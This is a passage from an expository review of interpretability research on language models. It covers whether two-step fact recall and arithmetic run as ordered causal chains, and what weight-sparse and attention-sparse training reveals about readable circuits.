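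The averages combine types of question with very different success rates. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a particular national anthem, the second test succeeded in 82% to 89% of cases. But the test measures only the direction of the nudge's effect, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the route they studied may not be the one that largely determines the prediction. Their results show that the bridge can influence the answer, but not that the answer depends on it.

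Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied when each step happens in *Hopping Too Late*. They copied the activation at "Imagine" into a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and let the model describe the copied item. If the model produced "John Lennon", they counted the bridge as present. They had first removed every question that the model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This filter removes questions that the model can answer by adding separate contributions from "spouse" and "Imagine", but not those where the sum also needs a contribution from "performer".

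Across six Llama and Pythia models, the bridge appeared at the end of the first description in 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly, and the final answer appeared at the last word in 71% to 86% of them. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17.

We would expect this order from a chain, but one result can appear before another without causing it. Biran and colleagues therefore blocked attention from the last word to the first description, seven layers at a time, and looked for the bridge at the last word. By at least one of their methods, they detected relevant information moving between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correct cases. In three of the six models, however, the bridge first appeared at the last word later, on average, than the answer did. This makes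 the timing weaker evidence for a chain but doesn't refute it, because the two averages cover different questions.

### Sending activations back to earlier layers

If a model identifies Lennon in its early layers, it has to look up his wife in later ones, and it could fail because only the layers it has already passed store that fact. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same word in an earlier layer, and ran the rest of the model again. This "back-patching" lets the model use its earlier layers again.

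Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the word. A question counted as corrected if any pair of an earlier and a later layer worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Repeating the procedure with activations from unrelated questions would show how often this many attempts would succeed by luck. Back-patching also gives the model extra processing, which might help whether or not it answers in ordered steps.

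If late lookups cause the failures, the bridge should also appear at a later layer when models answer incorrectly than when they answer correctly. It did in four of the six models, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Running out of layers is a plausible explanation for many of the failures, but these experiments don't quite establish it.

### Composing facts or remembering the combination

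A model's training data may also include the statement that Yoko Ono was married to the singer of "Imagine", in which case the model can answer the question in one step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) uses questions selected to make such memorised combinations unlikely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the best models tested, succeeded on only 8.4% and 7.6% of them without writing out the steps.

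When the bridge was a country, though, the success rates were 82.6% and 84.5%. When it was a year, they were 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall rates are so low that questions with a country as the bridge can have made up at most about a tenth of the set. The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions, so a single figure is not a very meaningful measure of how well a model composes facts. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

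A model can also use both routes for the same question, as the Dallas attribution graph suggested. Swapping Texas for California changed the answer to that question, but researchers have to make such swaps on many questions to find out how often the intermediate step matters.

### Swapping the intermediate step

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. They first needed to know how a model represents a word that it has not said. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, and averages this over a thousand texts:

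Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying this by the model's output matrix gives one direction for every word in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out a general tendency to produce the word, rather than the word's role in one sentence.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, similar swaps made the answer implied by the new concept the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

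This is a much stricter test than Yang and colleagues' nudge, because the answer has to change to a specific new one. If "spins webs" and "legs" had contributed directly to the answer 8, exchanging spider for ant would have left those contributions in place. The swap could still have worked for a trivial reason if the "spider" direction contained some of the representation of 8. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before working out the answer.

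They then tested how much of the effect passes through these word directions. For each intermediate concept, they built a separate representation by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. A combination of 25 word directions accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance in this representation, but swapping that part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values.

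For these questions, the word directions come close to being a bottleneck, which Mueller saw no reason to expect in anything smaller than the full residual stream. The failed swaps are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a direct association, the swap may have been too weak, or the concept may not correspond to a single token. For two-step questions in recent models, the evidence favours an ordered chain in most of the cases tested, and direct routes probably also contribute.

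### A shared space for intermediate results

If the "France" direction represents France, any later step that needs a country should be able to use it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in prompts about a country's capital, main language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once.

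Across 16 such relations, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. This resembles the earlier gap between bridges that are countries and bridges that are years. The two experiments used different models and methods, but both gaps could arise because a model can compose facts only when the intermediate result is in a form that its later layers can use.

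The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification was essentially unaffected, so the removal had not simply broken the model. But performance on trivia questions and translation also dropped sharply, so a task's dependence on the shared space does not closely track its number of steps. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

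### One-step facts as a sum

Each half of a two-step question requires recalling a fact, and the evidence that recall itself happens in ordered steps is weaker. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that, in a small dataset, several distinct mechanisms contributed to recalling a fact. Each was insufficient alone, but adding their contributions together gave the correct answer much more reliably, a pattern the paper calls the additive motif.

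Suppose a model has to name the country in which the Colosseum stands. One mechanism responds to the landmark and another to the request for a country, and they add these amounts to the logits:

| Possible answer | From "Colosseum" | From "country" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rome | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| France | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first mechanism alone would give "Rome" and the second would give "France". "Italy" ranks first only when their contributions are added. The contributions are few and separable, but neither depends on the other, so this decision would meet two requirements for a causal chain and fail the requirement of order. The attribution graph for Michael Jordan's sport had a similar form.

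Gurnee and colleagues likewise include one-step recall among the tasks that mostly don't need the shared space, so a sum of votes describes the recall of simple facts better than a chain does. Two-step questions could still be solved in a chain, because each link could be a sum. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", they may have changed one of the votes in the second sum, while the votes from "number of legs" stayed the same.

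### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers disagree more about arithmetic, and there are three accounts of how language models add. In the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path estimates the rough size of a sum such as 36 + 59, while another finds its last digit exactly.

1. Some features respond to approximate values and indicate that one number is in the mid-thirties and the other is close to 60. Later features use this to favour sums of about the right size, say from 88 to 97.
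2. Other features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9. A feature for this pair of digits, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table, favours sums that end in 5.
3. The only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95, so it gets support from both paths.

The exact range is an example, but it can't be much wider. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path showed only that one number was in the thirties and the other in the fifties, the sum could be anything from 80 to 98, and both 85 and 95 would fit. Children learn to solve this problem by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1 to the next column. On Lindsey and colleagues' account, the model doesn't need to carry because the rough estimate is precise enough to determine the first digit.

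Each path has a short sequence of steps, from the digits to a property of the sum, but neither depends on the other's result. We could test this by disabling one path at a time. The model should make errors such as 94 or 96 without the last-digit path, and errors such as 85 or 105 without the rough estimate.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes a looser mechanism, a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to narrow numerical patterns and raise the scores of matching answers. On this account, the correct answer gets the highest score because it matches the most patterns. For example, the paper assigns one neuron in layer 30 to two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and another for results that match the pattern 005. The neuron most strongly promotes "5", "005" and "05", which fit these rules. But the next three numbers on its list are 948, 891 and 349, which match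 neither rule, so other contributions have to outweigh these mistakes.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that models add using an algorithm, a version of the Clock that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer trained on modular addition. In this version, the model represents each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. In the main model studied, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then use the sum's helix to raise the score of the answer. This helix has only nine parameters, but in some layers it fitted the activations at the last token better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

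Suppose the problem is 36 + 59 and one circle repeats every 10 numbers, so that each increase of 1 is a turn of 36°. The number 36 is at the same place as 6, at 216°, and 59 is at the same place as 9, at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On a second circle that repeats every 100 numbers, each increase of 1 is a turn of only 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. A small error in this angle would give 94 or 96, so the second circle shows roughly how large the sum is but is unreliable for its last digit.

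### Whether the three accounts conflict

In this example, the two circles serve the same function as the two paths in the addition graph, so the trigonometric account and the graphs may describe the same computation in different terms. The rules could also describe this computation, since a neuron that activates for one stretch of the large circle would look like a rule about a range of numbers, and a neuron that activates for one position on the small circle would look like a rule about the last digit. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warned that the addition table in the graphs could itself be a helix that the transcoders have broken up.

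The accounts do conflict over how the two numbers combine. The Clock multiplies sines and cosines by the same formula for every pair of numbers, while a table or a collection of rules handles different pairs separately. The paper on trigonometry treats the helix for the sum as compelling evidence for the Clock, because computing that helix is the algorithm's central step. But a table that returned the right position for each pair of digits would produce the same helix. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks also placed numbers on circles without using the Clock, so a circular representation alone does not show that a network uses it.

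A model's errors might settle whether it adds using separate rules or one formula. If it uses separate rules, disabling a few neurons should affect particular groups of sums and leave the others intact. If it uses one formula, damaging the small circle should disrupt last digits across the whole range of numbers.

For a single addition, the evidence favours parallel paths that merge. The bag of heuristics is closer to a sum of many rules' contributions, but the two descriptions may differ mostly in how they group the rules. If most of the rules concern either size or last digits, they amount to two paths, but if they overlap in many unrelated ways, a small number of paths can't summarise them.

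### Calculations with several operations

The order of steps is clearer when one result feeds into the next. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and used the Jacobian lens to track the intermediate results. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking roughly 70% of the way through the network, 42 reached it about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. They report that the same depths mattered for the answer when they used activation patching. This is good evidence for a chain, at least for this kind of expression. However, all three numbers had risen in the ranking together before they separated. The model may begin to narrow down the later results before it has finished the first, or the earlier layers may favour many numbers of about the right size.

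These numbers appear in order, yet none of the 48 swaps between number words worked at normal strength. To explain this, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the shared space, or that it may represent a number in a way that does not line up with the direction for that number's name. Another of their experiments seems to favour the second explanation. They asked a model for the number of characters in a line of text, and it answered 46. When they swapped the directions for all the numbers in the forties with those for the matching numbers in the sixties, the answer became 65, close to the 66 expected from a perfect swap. On a helix, neighbouring numbers have similar positions, so the representation of 46 would overlap with the directions for 45 and 47. Swapping one direction would then leave much of the original number in place, while swapping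 the whole group would move most of it.

The same swap did not change where the model broke the line when it only had to continue the passage with lines of the same length. Number words were also almost entirely absent from the lens. The model had to keep track of the line's length to place the break, so a decision can depend on a number that never passes through the shared space.

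## Models trained to have few connections

The models in these experiments were trained to predict text, not to reach their answers in steps that a person could follow. Some researchers have tried to build models that do. If a language model has to work with very few connections, its decisions may break into short, readable circuits. That would show that such circuits are enough to perform the task, but it is less clear what we could conclude about ordinary models.

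### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a neuron read from only a handful of the residual stream's 2,048 coordinates.

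Sparse training also gives the coordinates a meaning they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what a dense model computes if its matrices rotate too, but it would fill a sparse model's matrices with non-zero weights. Sparse training therefore favours some sets of coordinates over others, so researchers can treat single coordinates as parts of the model.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it.

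1. Treat as a node every neuron, every coordinate of a head's queries, keys and values, and every coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream.
2. Give each node an adjustable number that determines whether the circuit keeps it.
3. Fix every deleted node at its average activation over the training text.
4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes.
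5. Choose the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86.

The averages in the third step come from Python code in general, so the circuit also has to supply the information that a task's prompts share, such as that a string is about to close. This makes the test harder than many mean ablations in dense models.

When a sparse and a dense model predicted the training text equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. However, Gao and colleagues mainly measure size in edges, meaning non-zero weights between two nodes, which somewhat favours sparse models. If ten coordinates feed ten neurons, a dense model's circuit counts all 100 edges between them, even if most of those weights matter little, because the search can delete nodes but not single edges. A sparse model's circuit counts only the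 few edges whose weights are non-zero after training.

Learned masks can assemble circuits that the full model does not use, so Gao and colleagues also deleted each circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact. This severely damaged the model's performance on the corresponding task. Repeating the search with a penalty on edges it had already used would help check whether each task has only one circuit.

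### Three circuits read by hand

The team then picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from that position. This circuit meets the requirements for a causal chain well because it has few parts with different roles, and the head depends on the neurons' signals.

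Another circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that place and copies the value's type from there. The second head could not find the right place without the first, much as induction heads rely on previous token heads. Gao and colleagues inferred this algorithm by inspecting the circuit, which they describe as only partially interpretable.

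The most informative circuit determines whether a list should end with "]" or "]]". If the list contains another list, the model has to close both.

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a "bracket detector".
2. An attention head in layer 2 spreads its attention almost evenly over the preceding text, so it writes the detector's average value to the residual stream.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a fixed threshold. If the average is high enough, the head raises the score of "]]".

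The circuit therefore measures how common brackets are rather than counting them, and this measure is a good guide to nesting only if the text has a typical length. Suppose the detector is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for everything else, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
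| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | "]", wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | "]]", wrong |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both kinds of error in the full model, then produced them. The full model gave the wrong answer on long nested lists, and its failures tracked the strength of the averaged signal. A comment containing unmatched brackets made it close a flat list twice. These tests are more convincing than a faithfulness score because a circuit that merely happened to get the right answers would not be expected to predict the full model's mistakes.

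Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, possibly because they use the same method. But attention always takes a weighted average, so any method that spreads attention over the whole list could suffer from the same dilution.

This description simplifies the bracket circuit. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer, and strengthened two activations to compensate. They argue that the removed parts were redundant. For example, layer 3 wrote almost the same signal as layer 2 to the same coordinate. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.004, so most of the contribution was a copy. Training a model to have very few connections therefore does not eliminate redundancy.

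The researchers also acknowledge limits to the tests. In early experiments, the circuits performed much worse when deleted nodes took values from random passages instead of being held at their averages, so variation in those nodes can evidently still disturb the answer. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

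### The cost, and a link to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match the most capable models. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

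For a model of a given size, zeroing more weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The extra computation reflects both the inefficiency of the hardware and any real disadvantage of sparse circuits, so it isn't evidence that readable algorithms are 100 times worse than unreadable ones.

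To study dense models without this drawback, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one. "Bridges" translate each layer's activations between the two models in both directions. The training rewarded accurate translation and matching the dense model's answers in hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

The team then changed one coordinate in the sparse model to mimic a string that opened with a single quotation mark instead of a double one. When they translated the change and added it to the dense model's activations, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change for a task that involved predicting a colon or a new line had a weaker effect.

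This experiment shows that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and that the direction can influence its answer. The researchers changed one point in the chain and measured only the output, so they did not establish that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps as the sparse model. The sparse model was also trained to match this dense model, so some of the resemblance comes from that training.

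### Removing attention from an existing model

A cheaper approach is to take a trained model and make only its attention sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They put a gate on every attention edge, which is the connection through which one token receives information from another within a head:

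attention output = Σ gate × attention weight × value

Each gate is either 0 or 1, and its probability of opening depends on the two tokens. Further training minimised the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's prediction loss. The penalty on open gates grew when the loss was below the limit and shrank when it was above.

After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo used 0.44%. Training allowed GPT-2's loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 nats and OLMo's from 2.25 to 2.29, and OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. It took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single graphics processor. The models therefore don't need most of their attention edges if they can adapt to losing them, at least on texts of up to 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

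The circuits also became smaller. Accounting for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter on a copying task took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. On tasks such as indirect object identification, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The reduction in heads is more meaningful, because a model that has lost over 99% of its edges will tend to have circuits with fewer edges.

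Training a model to have few connections can reduce the number of parts involved in a decision without making the decision more sequential. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. The five heads worked in parallel, each copying information directly to the end of the prompt. The method also leaves the MLP layers dense.

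Draye and colleagues say that dense models often rely on "overly distributed circuits", which they did not aim to preserve. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40% to 50%. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many heads they compared. Two random sets of 10 from GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 7% of their members, and two random sets of 60 would share over 40%. For attention edges, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. They conclude that the training reorganised the computation rather than just removing unimportant connections.

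They also trained two small transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on attention edges and one without. Both added correctly. For each digit of the answer, the sparse model attended first to the digits to be added and then to the carried digit, if there was one. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spread over all the positions. A transformer can therefore do this task in clear steps, but ordinary training did not produce them.

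### A model with few active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* limits how many neurons are active but does not make the weights sparse. Its main model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at each token, so the model uses at most 40 MLP neurons per token.

The researchers looked for circuits that could reproduce a single prediction with every other MLP neuron set to zero. After the 11-neuron circuit for "eat", they tried 15 more prompts, and 14 of them reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer. The median circuit had 12 neurons. This is strong evidence that a few neurons can be enough to reproduce a prediction, but the model's design guarantees that few are active, and the count leaves out attention.

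The completeness scores were less consistent. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them left 90% of it. The researchers attribute such cases to redundant pathways. For "mirror" and one other word, even removing a circuit of 50 neurons left the probability above a fifth of its original value.

Limiting the number of active neurons seems to reduce efficiency less than zeroing weights does. The sparse model needed MLP layers eight times as wide as a dense model's to reach the same loss. The researchers estimate from 35 models of different widths that reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. They tested this only on small models and simple stories.

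To study how a sparse computation might come to look diffuse, they also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, which had 8,192. Most of the activity associated with a sparse neuron fell on about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. Someone who examined only the dense layer would see neurons with many unrelated roles, even though that layer was imitating one with only eight active parts at a time.

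### What counts as the same circuit

Whether dense and sparse models appear to use the same mechanism depends partly on how researchers extract and compare their circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The proofs are written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A simple proof might combine proofs of p and q into a proof of "p and q". A compound proof might then use that result to prove "(p and q) or r".

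Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, a much lower share than in OpenAI's sparsest models. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit, and the lists had an overlap of 0.67. Most of this overlap came from how the program broke ties, so it is not good evidence that the models share a mechanism. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the program listed tied heads in order of their index. If 100 heads were tied for ten places, it would pick the same ten in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

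They also grouped connections by layer, by the types of component they joined, and by whether those components belonged to the circuits for simple proofs. The groups had an overlap of 0.16, about what random selection would give. By the same measure, the overlap was 0.36 between dense models that differed only in their random seeds, and 0.33 between a dense model and one with half its weights at zero. Moderate sparsity therefore changed the circuits about as much as a new random seed did, and greater sparsity changed them more. Each comparison between levels of sparsity used only one pair of models, so the exact figures could easily vary.

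The choice of circuit also affected which models seemed simplest. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds:

- a "core circuit" of attention outputs and neurons that preserves the right answers
- a broader graph that adds the components these parts read from and write to
- a "pruning graph", the smallest set tested that keeps the loss below a limit

Averaged over several levels of sparsity, models that learned simple proofs before compound ones had the smallest core circuits, but at the main loss limit, models trained only on compound proofs had the smallest pruning graphs. The core circuits still included between 51% and 78% of the candidate components on average.

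One of their interventions gives better evidence for separable parts. In the 75%-sparse model, they removed the components that appeared in a compound proof's circuit but not in the circuits for the simple proofs it contained. Accuracy on the five kinds of compound proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The model therefore had some parts that mattered specifically for combining proofs, though how much it depended on them varied widely across the five kinds.

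### Whether sparse training reveals chains or creates them

An optimist could argue that language models can use short causal chains but that ordinary training doesn't favor them. Draye and colleagues' results support this, because GPT-2 kept almost all its predictive ability after losing over 99% of its attention edges, which should have been impossible if its original circuits had to be diffuse to work. Arora and colleagues' small neuron circuits for verb agreement suggest that ordinary models may also be less diffuse than they look.

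A sceptic could reply that researchers wouldn't need to impose short chains if ordinary models already had them. The weight-sparse models needed a constraint at every training step, and OLMo needed 400,000 further steps to make its attention sparse. Its circuits changed enough that Draye and colleagues call the result a reorganisation. On this view, a readable circuit in a sparse model shows one way to do a task but doesn't explain how GPT-2 does it, just as the Clock algorithm doesn't explain a Pizza network.

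Someone can believe that diffuseness is a product of training and still agree with the sceptic about every dense model now in use. The two positions differ on whether a dense model carries out the same steps as a sparse one in a compressed form, or does something else that gives the same answers. The imitation experiment in *Sparse Transformer* shows that a dense layer can hide a sparse computation, but that layer had learned from a sparse one, so the result may not extend to GPT-2, which had not.

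The low overlap between dense and sparse circuits cannot settle this, because Chen and colleagues' two circuits for GPT-2 small also had little in common. The dense and sparse circuits would have to differ more than circuits from repeated searches of one model, and more than circuits from two dense models trained with different seeds.

A more direct test would be to run the original GPT-2 with only the nine heads from the sparse version's copying circuit and compare the result with random sets of nine. The extra training exposed an existing chain if those heads already accounted for most of the original model's copying, and probably created one if they contributed little. In the second case, copies of the model saved during the extra training could show when those heads began to do most of the copying.

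Researchers could use the bridges to test the order of the steps. For the bracket task, they could translate the average-bracket signal into a dense model, raise it, and check whether the translated threshold signal rises and the model switches from "]" to "]]". They could then raise the average-bracket signal again while holding the threshold signal fixed. If the effect on the answer disappears, the dense model uses the two steps in that order. Removing both signals would show how much of the original decision depended on them. As a control, the same test should fail on a dense model with random weights.

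Success on brackets would not show whether harder decisions have short chains. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce extremely large circuits even if their method worked well, and they accept that some of it may have no simple description. To find out, researchers would have to train sparse models on increasingly hard tasks and measure whether the circuits grow in proportion to the number of steps each task requires, or much faster.
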